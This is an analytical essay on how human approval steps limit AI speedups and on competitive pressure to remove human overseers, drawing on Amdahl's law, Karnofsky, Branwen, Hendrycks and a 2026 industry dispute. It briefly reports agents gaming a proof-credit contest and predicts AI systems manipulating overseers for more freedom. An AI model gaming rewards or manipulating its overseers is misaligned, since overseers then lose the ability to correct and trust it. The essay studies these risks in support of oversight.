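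In his report, Drexler conceded some decisions to machines, accepting that whoever waits for a person in missile defense or high-frequency trading may lose. He thought strategy was different, because quality matters more than speed and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A leader in a hurry could choose among them by instinct. People can also decide in advance how to respond to sudden events. Planners revise US nuclear strategy over decades, for example, but it allows for an immediate counterstrike. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler kept the same division of labor, with AI systems competing to produce plans and people choosing among them with AI advice.

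This is a fair answer to the worry about time, up to a point. If a firm makes one strategic choice a quarter and its whole business speeds up a hundredfold, it would face one about once a day, which a person can manage. At ten thousand times the speed, it would face one every 13 minutes. Most businesses couldn't get near that speed, because their customers and suppliers wouldn't speed up to match.

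This view is a weaker answer to the example of the chief executive, where the problem is that the executive's choices add nothing. McCluskey (2022), in *Agenty AGI How Tempting*, found support for this worry in chess, where people working with computers did well for about a decade before human mistakes made them mostly a liability. But chess players agree on what counts as winning, so the person could contribute only skill. The owner of a firm also decides what the firm is for, which business skill can't settle. McCluskey thought the pressure would probably still apply, because people would make mistakes when checking individual decisions against their own aims.

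McCluskey did not accept Ngo's point about understandable parts as a general rule, since such parts can be easier to repair and build on. But he was unwilling to bet that this advantage would keep human-controlled services competitive. He guessed that services with human-level ability would arrive between a few months and ten years before systems with broad goals of their own. If he is right, Drexler's arrangement may work well for a time and then come under pressure. The writer Gwern Branwen, whose case for agents McCluskey discussed, expected that pressure to favor agents over tools.

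### Whether more output means more value

A speedup of 90 measures how much work gets done, but the firm cares about what the work is worth. The firm started the project to move the records, and it thought of comparing old invoices with bank statements because machine time had become cheap. If each extra hour of the old agent's work is worth a tenth as much as each of the first 36 hours, a hundredfold increase in machine work makes the result only about 11 times as valuable.

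Lu distinguishes work that can run in parallel from work where extra computing continues to improve the result. One method of drawing realistic images traces many rays of light for every point in the picture, and each additional ray makes the image a little better. Once a trained model can clean up an image made from a few rays, tracing more adds little, even though the computer can do it as easily as before. By Lu's test, the firm gains from checking its old invoices only until it has found the errors.

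Some evidence suggests that extra output can fail to become finished work. Liang cites a Google survey of about 39,000 professionals, in which 75% said AI made them feel more productive. But a 25% increase in AI use was associated with a 1.5% fall in how fast teams delivered software and a 7.2% fall in its stability. Liang also cites records from more than 10,000 developers at 1,255 teams, which showed developers writing more code while their companies delivered no faster. These findings are correlations based on tools in use in 2025 or earlier, and they don't measure what the software was worth. But they fit Wang's example, in which faster drafting mostly lengthened the queue for review.

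In Drexler's division of labor, AI systems would present options with their likely costs, benefits and risks, so that a person could choose without first producing or studying every plan. He warned that competition may reward systems whose advice is appealing rather than good, as it already rewards false news stories that attract attention. If the options were selected for their appeal, the person picking from them would be making the choice in name only.

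Even with honest advice, the benefit depends on how the firm uses its extra capacity. The lead can direct 24 tasks a day. If each task becomes a hundred times larger and the extra work is worth having, the firm gets much more from the same number of choices. If the agents instead produce a hundred times as many separate proposals, the lead receives 2,400 a day and can still consider only 24. Reviewing in batches or passing some choices to managers could raise that number, but somebody still has to decide which proposals are worth carrying out.

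## The view that waiting for people makes AI safer

A lead who can consider only 24 proposals a day slows the work, but also limits how much can go wrong in a day. Suppose agents need the lead's approval for each change to the firm's live customer records. An agent starts merging different customers who share a name, and nobody notices until a customer complains a day later. By then the agent has made at most 24 changes, however fast it runs. Without approvals, an agent that makes 10 changes an hour would have made 240, and one a hundred times faster would have made 24,000.

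The general argument starts from the fact that some actions are costly or impossible to undo. If each of these needs a person's decision, they can't happen faster than people decide. People then have time to notice an error, stop the work and learn from the error before the next action. As a rough formula,

harm before someone stops it = actions per day × days until someone notices × harm per action

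Faster machines can take more actions per day, and requiring approval limits that number. Approval may also help people notice mistakes sooner, since the lead might spot a wrong merge before it happens, but it doesn't reduce the harm each action does.

In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, the mathematician Po-Shen Loh (2026) compares this to driving, where people can safely go faster than they can run but not faster than they can steer. By that test, an agent can safely draft merges at any speed, as long as it can't carry them out faster than the lead can judge them.

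### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face sort AI systems into five levels by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which functions to run and when, though people still decide which functions exist. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code, which the researchers call full autonomy. They compare the benefits and risks of each level for 14 values, including privacy, accuracy and safety, and conclude that people face more risk as they hand over more control. The researchers prefer systems that leave someone able to say "no".

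The main historical example for this view is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were flying toward North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and command posts prepared for war. People discovered the error by comparing one warning system with another. The example supports the argument well, though the people involved had both time and a second source of information that did not share the first one's fault.

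The paper's conclusion rests on reasoning about each value, without measurements of how often agents at each level cause harm. It finds "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, but also lists benefits that grow with autonomy, such as getting more done with less guidance. Writing new code also seems the wrong place to draw the line. An agent with access to a bank account, one of the paper's examples, could empty the account using only functions that people had written. Under the argument from human decisions, the checkpoint would be at the payment, whoever wrote the code.

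### Karnofsky's case for tools

An earlier version of the argument would have kept AI from acting at all. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, did not recommend the institute to donors. The institute wanted to work out how to give a vastly powerful AI goals that suit people. Karnofsky thought that switching on such an AI was more than 90% likely to end in disaster, even if 100 leading experts had checked the theory. His main reason was that complex plans usually fail when people can't test them and adjust.

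Karnofsky proposed building "tools" instead of agents. Both would start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. An agent would then carry out the action, while a tool would display it, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route that the driver is free to ignore. Karnofsky expected that most software could be built as a tool, since a programmer can leave out the instruction to act.

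Readers debated the proposal in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. One thought the extra safety came largely from the added feedback. Another suggested that a tool could recommend changes to its own program, but people would have to make them. Others doubted that tools would stay tools, because cars, trading programs and aircraft autopilots are more useful when they act on their own. According to *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that tool AI is hard to build and that it isn't obvious developers should or would make general AI that way.

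Karnofsky had expected advanced AI to normally take the form of tools, and the spread of agents has proved him wrong. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had once thought the distinction between tools and agents might explain why so few experts worried about AI, but that he no longer believed the experts had such a reason. He had also become more hopeful about plans that lack feedback, though he still valued feedback highly. None of this shows that a tool is as dangerous as an agent, and his argument about feedback applies equally to an agent that has to stop for approval.

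### A minimum time for each cycle of AI research

Supporters of this view most want a human step when AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones. Suppose that in each cycle of improvement, a laboratory's machines spend ten days building and testing a new version, and then people spend two days deciding whether to use it in the next cycle. If the machine step shrinks to one hour, the cycle shrinks from 12 days to 49 hours.

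| Machine step | Human step | Full cycle | Cycles a year | Cycles a year with no human step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 2 days | 12 days | 30 | 37 |
| 5 days | 2 days | 7 days | 52 | 73 |
| 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 122 | 365 |
| 1 hour | 2 days | 49 hours | 179 | 8,760 |

The machines have become 240 times as fast, but the laboratory completes only about six times as many cycles. The laboratory can't complete more than 182 cycles a year, however fast the machines become.

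The human step matters most if each new version speeds up work on the next. Suppose the human step takes two days in every cycle, while the machine step starts at ten days and halves each time, falling to just under an hour by the ninth cycle. The first nine cycles take 20 days without people and 38 days with them. The next nine take less than an hour without people and 18 days with them. The human step less than doubles the time at first, when it is least needed, but later it gives people 18 days instead of under an hour to call a halt.

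Real laboratories are far from that point, and they also wait for things other than people. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) points out that training a large model takes months. A two-day decision adds about 2% to a three-month cycle. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, notes that AI speeds up the research but does not by itself supply more chips or data. Shortages of either slow the cycle whether or not anyone reviews it.

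People still take part in most of the smaller steps. Huxiu reports that by September 2026 AI made 91.3% of the code changes at Google DeepMind, but only 11.9% of requests to add code to a shared project went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. Their involvement has not prevented a large speedup. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR. The report estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as they would previously have done in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Human involvement therefore doesn't guarantee a slow pace, because a step sets a minimum time per cycle only if every cycle has to wait for it.

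Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes requiring such a step by law. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors, and those build theirs, without human intervention or understanding. A company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

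In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly short. If six more generations of models lead to an AI that people can no longer stop, six waits would give them only 84 extra days, while the proposed law would give them 360 to 540. Both figures are high estimates, because the company could continue research with its older models during each wait. Häggström wants the company to stop altogether, which Amodei considers infeasible and undesirable.

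Unlike the two-day step in the example, a waiting period can also end without anyone making a decision. It gives people time to test the model, and its value depends on whether they do so and can act on what they find.

### When one decision sets off more work

Requiring human approval limits the number of decisions, but a single decision can set off any amount of activity. One reader of Karnofsky's post illustrated this with a joke in which a program asks its user to press Enter for peace on earth. Two years later the only sound is crickets, implying that the action the user approved killed everyone.

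The laboratory could run into a milder form of this problem without changing its rules. Suppose its machines become 240 times as fast, but it still runs them for ten days before each two-day review. Each run now does work that used to take 2,400 days, or more than six and a half years. The laboratory makes as many decisions as before, but the machines do 240 times as much work between them. Gustafson's way of raising the speedup, which is to do more work in the same time, therefore weakens the protection that waiting for people provides.

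Even half an hour between reviews can be too long. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind put 100 agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some agents complained, and one sent the organizers a technical report with a fix. The contest collapsed about half an hour after the first agent found the trick, and the organizers read the complaints only afterwards. The agents could send warnings, but they did not have to wait for anyone to read them before continuing.

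Defenders of human approval can reply that each decision should permit only a limited amount of activity. The lead might approve changes to 50 records at a time, and only if the firm can reverse them. Karnofsky suggested a similar limit for AI that improves itself. The process would end after a set number of rounds or once the AI reached a set level of ability, and people would then have to decide whether to restart it.

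This reply works, but it reduces the speedup. If people permit only as much work per decision as the old machines did in ten days, the laboratory speeds up by a factor of six at most. It would speed up by a factor of 240 if it kept the ten-day runs and let the machines do as much as they can. The laboratory could, however, apply the limit only to dangerous work and let the machines do the rest without it.

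Waiting for approval makes AI safer only if the reviewer can tell what is dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues warn that actions that look safe one at a time can combine to do harm. An agent might ask permission to copy the customer list, then to install a backup program, then to open a connection to an outside server. The reviewer could reasonably approve all three and still let the customers' data leak. A limit on each action would not prevent this unless someone also reviewed the actions together.

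### Approving what nobody understands

If the people in the laboratory don't understand the new version and a manager just signs the form on the second day, the cycle still takes at least two days, but the signature catches no errors. The delay might help if somebody else is running tests and can stop the release. Otherwise the laboratory loses two days for no benefit. A manager who has signed a hundred harmless versions may also stop looking closely.

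In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, Amit Sahai (2026) accepts that involving people does not automatically improve a technical decision. He sees no reason for them to repeat by hand what an AI system does more reliably. He imagines an AI-designed one-terawatt fusion plant, with about a thousand times the output of a large nuclear reactor. It works on principles nobody had thought of, and robots are ready to build it. Before anyone approves construction, Sahai wants groups of people to understand why the design works and what justifies confidence in its safety. They would need to know, for instance, how to contain failures and what happens to the stored energy when the plant shuts down.

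Even if the AI supplies a mathematical proof that the plant is safe, the proof applies only to a model of the plant, and someone has to judge whether the real materials behave as the model assumes. Karnofsky had quoted a similar warning from Wei Dai, a commenter on the forum LessWrong. Dai wrote that people in cryptography often prove a design secure and then discover that the proof is wrong or that it used the wrong definition of security. A computer can now rule out most errors in the proof itself, but it can't check whether the definition covers everything that could go wrong at a power plant.

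This kind of understanding takes much longer than two days. Sahai imagines research groups spending a term or a year, with AI help, on one set of ideas from an AI system. If a laboratory needed a four-month study before each new version, it could complete no more than three cycles a year. AI could shorten the study by explaining its own designs, but then the reviewers would depend on the system they were checking. In 1980 the second warning system was useful because its readings could differ from those of the first.

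Sahai also considers leaving the whole decision to AI, which he calls a serious position. He rejects it because people would then live with enormous decisions whose reasons no human community understood. His argument is about who should choose the future, and it would hold even if AI made fewer mistakes than people. Someone who cares only about preventing accidents could accept AI approval of the plant once AI reviewers had a better record than human ones. But for a plant unlike any before it, neither kind of reviewer has a record to go by, and building a much smaller plant first would help both.

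Sahai proposes training many more people who can do this work and having them ready for whatever AI discovers next. Loh wants an expert in charge at every point where AI could do serious damage, from banking to drinking water, and expects there to be far more such points than experts. He concludes that AI companies will have to slow down to the pace of the people who can oversee them, or disasters will force them to. The companies could instead leave the posts empty or fill them with people who approve everything.

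## The view that the limit gives competitors a reason to remove people

On this view, human direction does limit the speed of AI work, but competing companies will end the limit by removing the people. A company that has an expert approve every dangerous action works more slowly than a rival that doesn't. The faster the machines become, the more a company gains by removing the expert.

### How much speed a competitor gains

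With a person in the loop, a job takes s + (1 − s)/N. Suppose a machine takes over the human steps too, and does them N times as fast as the person did. The whole job then takes 1/N. Dividing the first time by the second gives the gain from removing the person:

gain = (s + (1 − s)/N) / (1/N) = 1 + s(N − 1)

The table uses s = 0.05, which is 2 hours of human direction in a 40-hour project.

| Machine speedup (N) | Overall speedup with the person | Overall speedup without the person | Gain from removal |
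|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 10 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 100 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 1,000 | 51 |

When N rises from 100 to 1,000, a firm that keeps the person becomes only a sixth faster, while a firm without the person becomes ten times as fast.

The gain is a ratio, though, and a firm with a single project may care more about the hours saved. Removing the person saves this firm 1.8 hours at N = 10 and just under 2 hours at N = 1,000, so faster machines add little to the saving. The benefit keeps growing only if the firm can use the extra speed, for example because it has a long queue of other projects or customers who compare its delivery times with a rival's. The AI laboratory with a two-day human step can also use the speed, because each cycle of its research speeds up the next.

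### When removal pays

A firm that thinks only of its own profit would follow a simple rule. It removes the person when

value of the time saved > expected cost of the errors the person would have caught

In the invoicing project, removing the lead saves about 4 hours. If each hour is worth $100 to the firm, including the lead's pay, the saving is $400. If there is a 1% chance that the agent makes a $50,000 mistake that the lead would have caught, the expected cost of removing the lead is $500, so the firm keeps the lead. With a better agent that makes such mistakes half as often, the expected cost falls to $250, and the firm gains by removing the lead.

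Competition can make the same 4 hours worth far more. Suppose two firms want a project with a $2,000 profit, and the customer chooses whichever delivers sooner, or tosses a coin if they are equally fast. A firm without a human lead is faster, but pays an average of $500 for errors on each project it wins. The first firm can expect to earn the following.

| | Rival keeps its lead | Rival removes its lead |
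|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its lead | $1,000 | $0 |
| Firm removes its lead | $1,500 | $750 |

The firm earns more by removing its human lead, whatever the rival does. But if both firms do this, each earns $750 instead of $1,000, because they are equally fast again and now have to pay for errors. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Competition can also reduce the cost of errors to the firm, though not to everyone else. If customers bear $40,000 of the $50,000 loss, the firm's expected cost is only $100. A firm close to bankruptcy may ignore the risk of a rare disaster, since it could not pay for one anyway.

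Liability can reverse this result by making firms pay for errors. If the law raises the expected cost of errors above $1,000 per project, neither firm gains by being the first to remove its lead. But if its rival has already removed its lead, a firm still does better to follow as long as that cost is below $2,000. A penalty large enough to keep both leads in their jobs may therefore be too small to bring them back after they have been removed.

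Customers can also give competitors a reason to keep people, by refusing to buy work that no person has checked. They would need a way to tell whether a person had really checked it.

### Branwen's case for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen uses Amdahl's law to argue against proposals, such as Karnofsky's, to build AI that only gives advice. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a high-frequency trading program takes to make a decision, the program can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. Branwen calls this a "crippling disadvantage". He expects firms to replace the person with an AI that is better in one respect that matters, such as cost or speed, even if it is worse in many others.

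He also expects people to catch fewer errors over time. The more they trust an AI system, the less they check its answers, and they lose skills they no longer practice, as drivers do when they rely on GPS. In computer-assisted chess, human mistakes came to decide games, and these were sometimes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Once a person causes more errors than they catch, a firm would gain by removing them even if it were under no time pressure.

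Second, Branwen argues that agents will also be more intelligent. An AI that can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a question or which experiment to run next can learn more from the same amount of computing. As a simple proof, he points out that an agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so if it has learned when acting helps, it should do at least as well as a system that can only advise.

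An agent could do a lot of damage while it is still learning when to hold back. Also, most of the choices that make an agent more intelligent are not the ones people most want to control. A firm can let an AI choose its own training examples and still require approval for payments. Even a trading firm can let a program trade without asking and limit how much it may lose. Competition therefore gives firms a reason to remove people from many small decisions, but a much weaker reason to remove them from decisions where a mistake would be very expensive.

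High-frequency trading is also an extreme case, since few customers would notice if their invoices moved to a new database 4 hours sooner. Branwen allows that regulation, fear of rare disasters, and failures that hit many systems at once could slow or stop the adoption of agents. But he argues that the pressure would remain, and that people would prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse".

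He was right that agents would spread. *Aren't AIs just tools?* gives the same commercial explanation, that laboratories make AI more agentic because users want it. But a company can adopt agents without removing people. At Google DeepMind, for example, AI makes most of the code changes, but people still guide it repeatedly.

### Hendrycks on natural selection

Branwen's argument needs firms to decide that people are no longer worth the delay. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that people could lose control even if many firms and developers choose otherwise, because those that give AI more freedom will outcompete them. He points out that natural selection does not require biology. It happens wherever three conditions hold, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

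- Variation: individuals differ. Some agents, for example, stop for approval more often than others.
- Retention: new versions resemble earlier ones. Developers build new agents on old ones, and firms copy whatever works for their competitors.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster. An agent that finishes sooner may win more users.

Given time, even a modest growth advantage is enough for firms that let agents work without approval to take over most of an industry. If such firms start with 1% of the business and their sales grow by 20% a year relative to everyone else's, they will have about half the business after 25 years and about 99% after 50, even if no other firm changes its policy. If their sales doubled each year relative to the rest, they would reach half in under seven years.

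Hendrycks expects people to check AI systems' work carefully at first. Once it has needed no correction for months or years, oversight will be "removed in the name of efficiency". He predicts that firms will replace detailed instructions with open-ended goals, and may let AI systems control bank accounts and hire and fire employees.

A clean record is a good reason to expect few errors, but it is weak evidence about rare, expensive ones. An agent that makes a serious mistake once in 100 tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without one. If each mistake costs $50,000, these mistakes cost the firm an average of $500 per task. The firm could easily remove the lead after a good year and regret it later.

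Hendrycks's most controversial claim is that selection will favor selfish AI systems, by which he means those that spread at the expense of people, whether or not they intend to. He expects an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" to do better than one that must never break it, because it has more options. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, counts AI systems as selfish if they help developers build more intelligent successors that people understand less well. Hendrycks expects some selfish agents to manipulate their overseers into giving them more freedom, which would make each loss of control more likely to lead to another.

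Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already works this way. IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers then moved to systems that teach themselves, which perform better but are harder to understand. He acknowledges that companies have some economic incentives to make AI safer, but thinks the demand for performance outweighs them.

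The best reply is that Lewontin's conditions show that selection will occur, but not which traits it will favor. That depends on what buyers and courts reward. If firms must pay for the damage their agents do, agents that ask before acting may spread faster than those that don't. Hendrycks's own list of traits that help an AI spread begins with being useful to its user. He adds that appearing useful also works, which is a fair point when users can't check the results.

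Hendrycks also assumes much of what he wants to prove in his timescale. He suggests that millions or billions of generations of AI could pass in one human lifetime, but this could happen only if people no longer decided which systems to develop and copy. As long as people make those decisions, selection can go no faster than they make them. That leaves more time for the regulation he recommends, and he accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent the competition altogether.

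### Losing influence without selfish AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that AI systems seek power. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work. Businesses need workers, who spend their wages on things they want, and states need taxpayers. If AI does the work and makes the decisions, people can lose their influence without anyone planning a takeover.

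Kulveit and colleagues expect strict human oversight to put companies at a significant disadvantage, perhaps enough to make them uncompetitive. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but face few equivalent costs for AI. And if companies expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to train people for it. Less training could further strengthen the case for removing human reviewers, because they would catch fewer errors.

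The paper also argues that liability rules may not keep people in place, because a law that makes it unprofitable to remove them today might not last. Governments write these rules, and companies that grow rich by replacing people can spend some of the money on changing them. A government funded by taxes on AI profits, rather than wages, also has less reason to care what its citizens want.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this and similar scenarios for assuming that technology will progress without interruption. If progress stopped, N would stop growing, and so would the gain from removing people. The existing gain would remain, though, so the objection is a better reason to think the process could stall than to think it won't start.

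A more serious gap in the argument is the lack of any estimate of the disadvantage's size. At s = 0.05 and N = 10, a firm with human oversight works at about 69% of the speed of one without, and a reputation for fewer mistakes could easily make up for that. At N = 1,000 it works at 2% of the speed, which only customers who cared very little about speed would accept. Also, not all companies want weaker rules. A firm that pays for careful review gains from strict liability, which raises the costs of rivals that skip review.

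### The dispute among AI leaders in November 2026

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published on the news site Axios on November 25, 2026, Mills (2026) reported that many people at Anthropic think humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. According to people familiar with the company's internal discussions, some employees expected this to happen and thought that in many cases it should. As Mills describes it, they reason that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use once statistics show they are safer.

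Making worse decisions would be a reason to remove people even if there were no rivals and no hurry, so this argument is separate from the one about competition. But one of Dario Amodei's past remarks that Mills collected does concern competition. He said that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. He also said that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but that in many other cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

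Leaders of rival companies had been publicly criticizing the idea of a handover to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

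Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". He distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it complete a task. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he, too, called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". His view of tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish was "mixed". He wrote that more autonomy for AI in such work was "clearly desirable in many cases", but that society might need to slow or stop some uses to give people time to adapt to job losses. He also thought that AI systems building their own successors might need limits.

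He then accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed about the slogans. Axios stood by its story.

Amodei holds that saving time can never justify letting AI govern, but that for most tasks the time saved does count in favor of using it. Some tasks, however, involve power over other people. When an agent decides which of a firm's unpaid invoices to send to a debt collector, its decision could ruin one of the firm's customers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could lose most of their influence through tasks like this, without anyone ever handing government to AI.

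Commentators disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with his other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer that Amodei supports a handover, based on his essays and on more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objected that nobody had voted to replace people with machines in the first place.

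Leaders' own wishes may matter less than their expectations of what competitors will do. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in an October lecture that the AI industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will take over from people. He said people agree on this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who said that permanent rule by AI was "not my preferred outcome" but could see no alternative. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who wrote that organizations end up giving more of themselves over to AI, whatever their original goal.

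These people know the pressures firsthand, but it is convenient for a company to believe that it has no choice. The belief can also be self-fulfilling. In the example of the two firms, when errors cost between $1,000 and $2,000 per project, a firm keeps its human lead if it expects its rival to do the same, and removes the lead if it doesn't.

It would therefore help if companies could see what their rivals were doing. Mowshowitz writes that the safety organization Apollo Research has called for AI companies to report to the government how much of their development they have automated. Such reports would have to cover who makes the decisions as well as how much AI produces. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic has said that Claude wrote more than 90% of its codebase in September, but a company could reach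 that figure whether people approved every change or nobody read the code.

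## Does the human share of the work stay fixed?

A company's gain from removing people, 1 + s(N − 1), depends on both the serial fraction s and the agents' speed N. The calculations so far mostly held s fixed while N rose, but if better agents also need less direction, s falls. With agents 100 times faster, removing people makes a company about six times faster when s is 0.05, but only 1.5 times faster when s is 0.005. A falling s would raise the limit on speed and weaken the reason to remove people.

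### Trading machine work for human direction

A firm can sometimes use extra machine work to save human time. The lead of the invoicing project might have the agent write 200 automatic tests, so that a glance at the results replaces an hour of reading code. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is economists' measure of how easily a firm can make such trades. Suppose human direction becomes 1% more expensive relative to machine work. Firms then use about 2% more machine work for each hour of direction if σ is 2, but only about 0.5% more if σ is 1/2.

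Let M be the amount of machine work and H the amount of human direction, each as a multiple of its starting amount. Output, Y, also starts at 1. The economists' formula is then

Y = (s × H^(−r) + (1 − s) × M^(−r))^(−1/r), where r = (1 − σ)/σ

When σ is 1/2, r is 1. If human direction stays at its starting amount and machine work rises to N, the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

This is Amdahl's law, with output in place of speed.

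If σ is below 1, r is positive, so the machine term shrinks towards zero as M grows and output approaches a limit of (1/s)^(σ/(1 − σ)). If σ is above 1, r is negative, so the machine term and output both grow without limit. Output also has no limit when σ is exactly 1, where the formula becomes Y = H^s × M^(1 − s). The table shows output for s = 0.1.

| σ | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
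| 0.25 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 7.2 | 39 | 146 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 63 | 501 | none |
| 2 | 8.7 | 83 | 816 | none |

When machines are ten times faster, the last three rows are hard to tell apart, even though only one of them has a limit. We may therefore learn little from early experience with faster agents about whether a limit exists. A limit of 1,000 would hardly matter to most firms.

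σ also determines whether people are necessary. If σ is below 1, output falls to zero when H does, but if σ is above 1, machines can produce something without human direction. Anthropic's model did this when it found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm.

### Weak links

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applied this formula to an economy made up of many tasks. They assumed an elasticity below 1 between tasks and called the result a "weak link" production function, because the tasks that improve slowly hold back total output. *Past Automation and Future A.I*, by Jones and Tonetti (2026), uses a similar model and notes that total output would remain finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks.

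Charles Jones, who worked on both models, illustrates the idea with computers. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites his observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. If computing had made up 2% of the economy and σ were 1/2, an unlimited supply of it would have raised output by only about 2%. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones adds that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

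These economists' argument resembles the delegation loop, but they do not assume that the human share stays fixed. In their models, people do each task until a machine can do it more cheaply. Aghion and his co-authors describe how the machines' share of income rises as machines take over more tasks, but falls as machine output becomes cheaper, because people then spend less of their income on it. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The economy approaches full automation, yet workers still earn about two-thirds of all income. A small share of the tasks can thus remain a large share of the cost, just as the lead's 4 hours became 92% of the time spent on the invoicing project once the agents were 100 times faster.

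Jones and Tonetti also estimated how much each effect has contributed to past productivity growth in American private business, meaning the growth in output that extra labor and equipment don't explain. If machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, 87% of the growth up to 2023 would not have happened. In terms of Amdahl's law, raising N without lowering s would have produced little of that growth. The figure is rough because the two economists relied on ChatGPT to tell them which tasks machines took over in which years, a step they call "heroic".

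Their forecasts depend on how quickly the last human tasks are automated. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over every task. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considers, and attributes the difference to earlier automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise thinks the two camps disagree largely because economists take bottlenecks more seriously.

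Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labor, which is close to Amdahl's 1/2. But capital includes buildings and trucks, so the estimate is weak evidence about agents and the people who direct them. They also point out that this elasticity differs from the σ between tasks once firms can move tasks from people to machines. Companies that use agents heavily are a better source of evidence on how the human share is changing in AI work.

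### Anthropic's study of its own staff

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) examines a company that has rebuilt its work around AI. The researchers used employment records, logs of AI use, counts of output in various jobs, staff surveys, Slack messages, calendars, hiring scorecards and interviews with 17 employees. They work for the company, which sells the AI agents they studied, and they published totals and charts but not the underlying data, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

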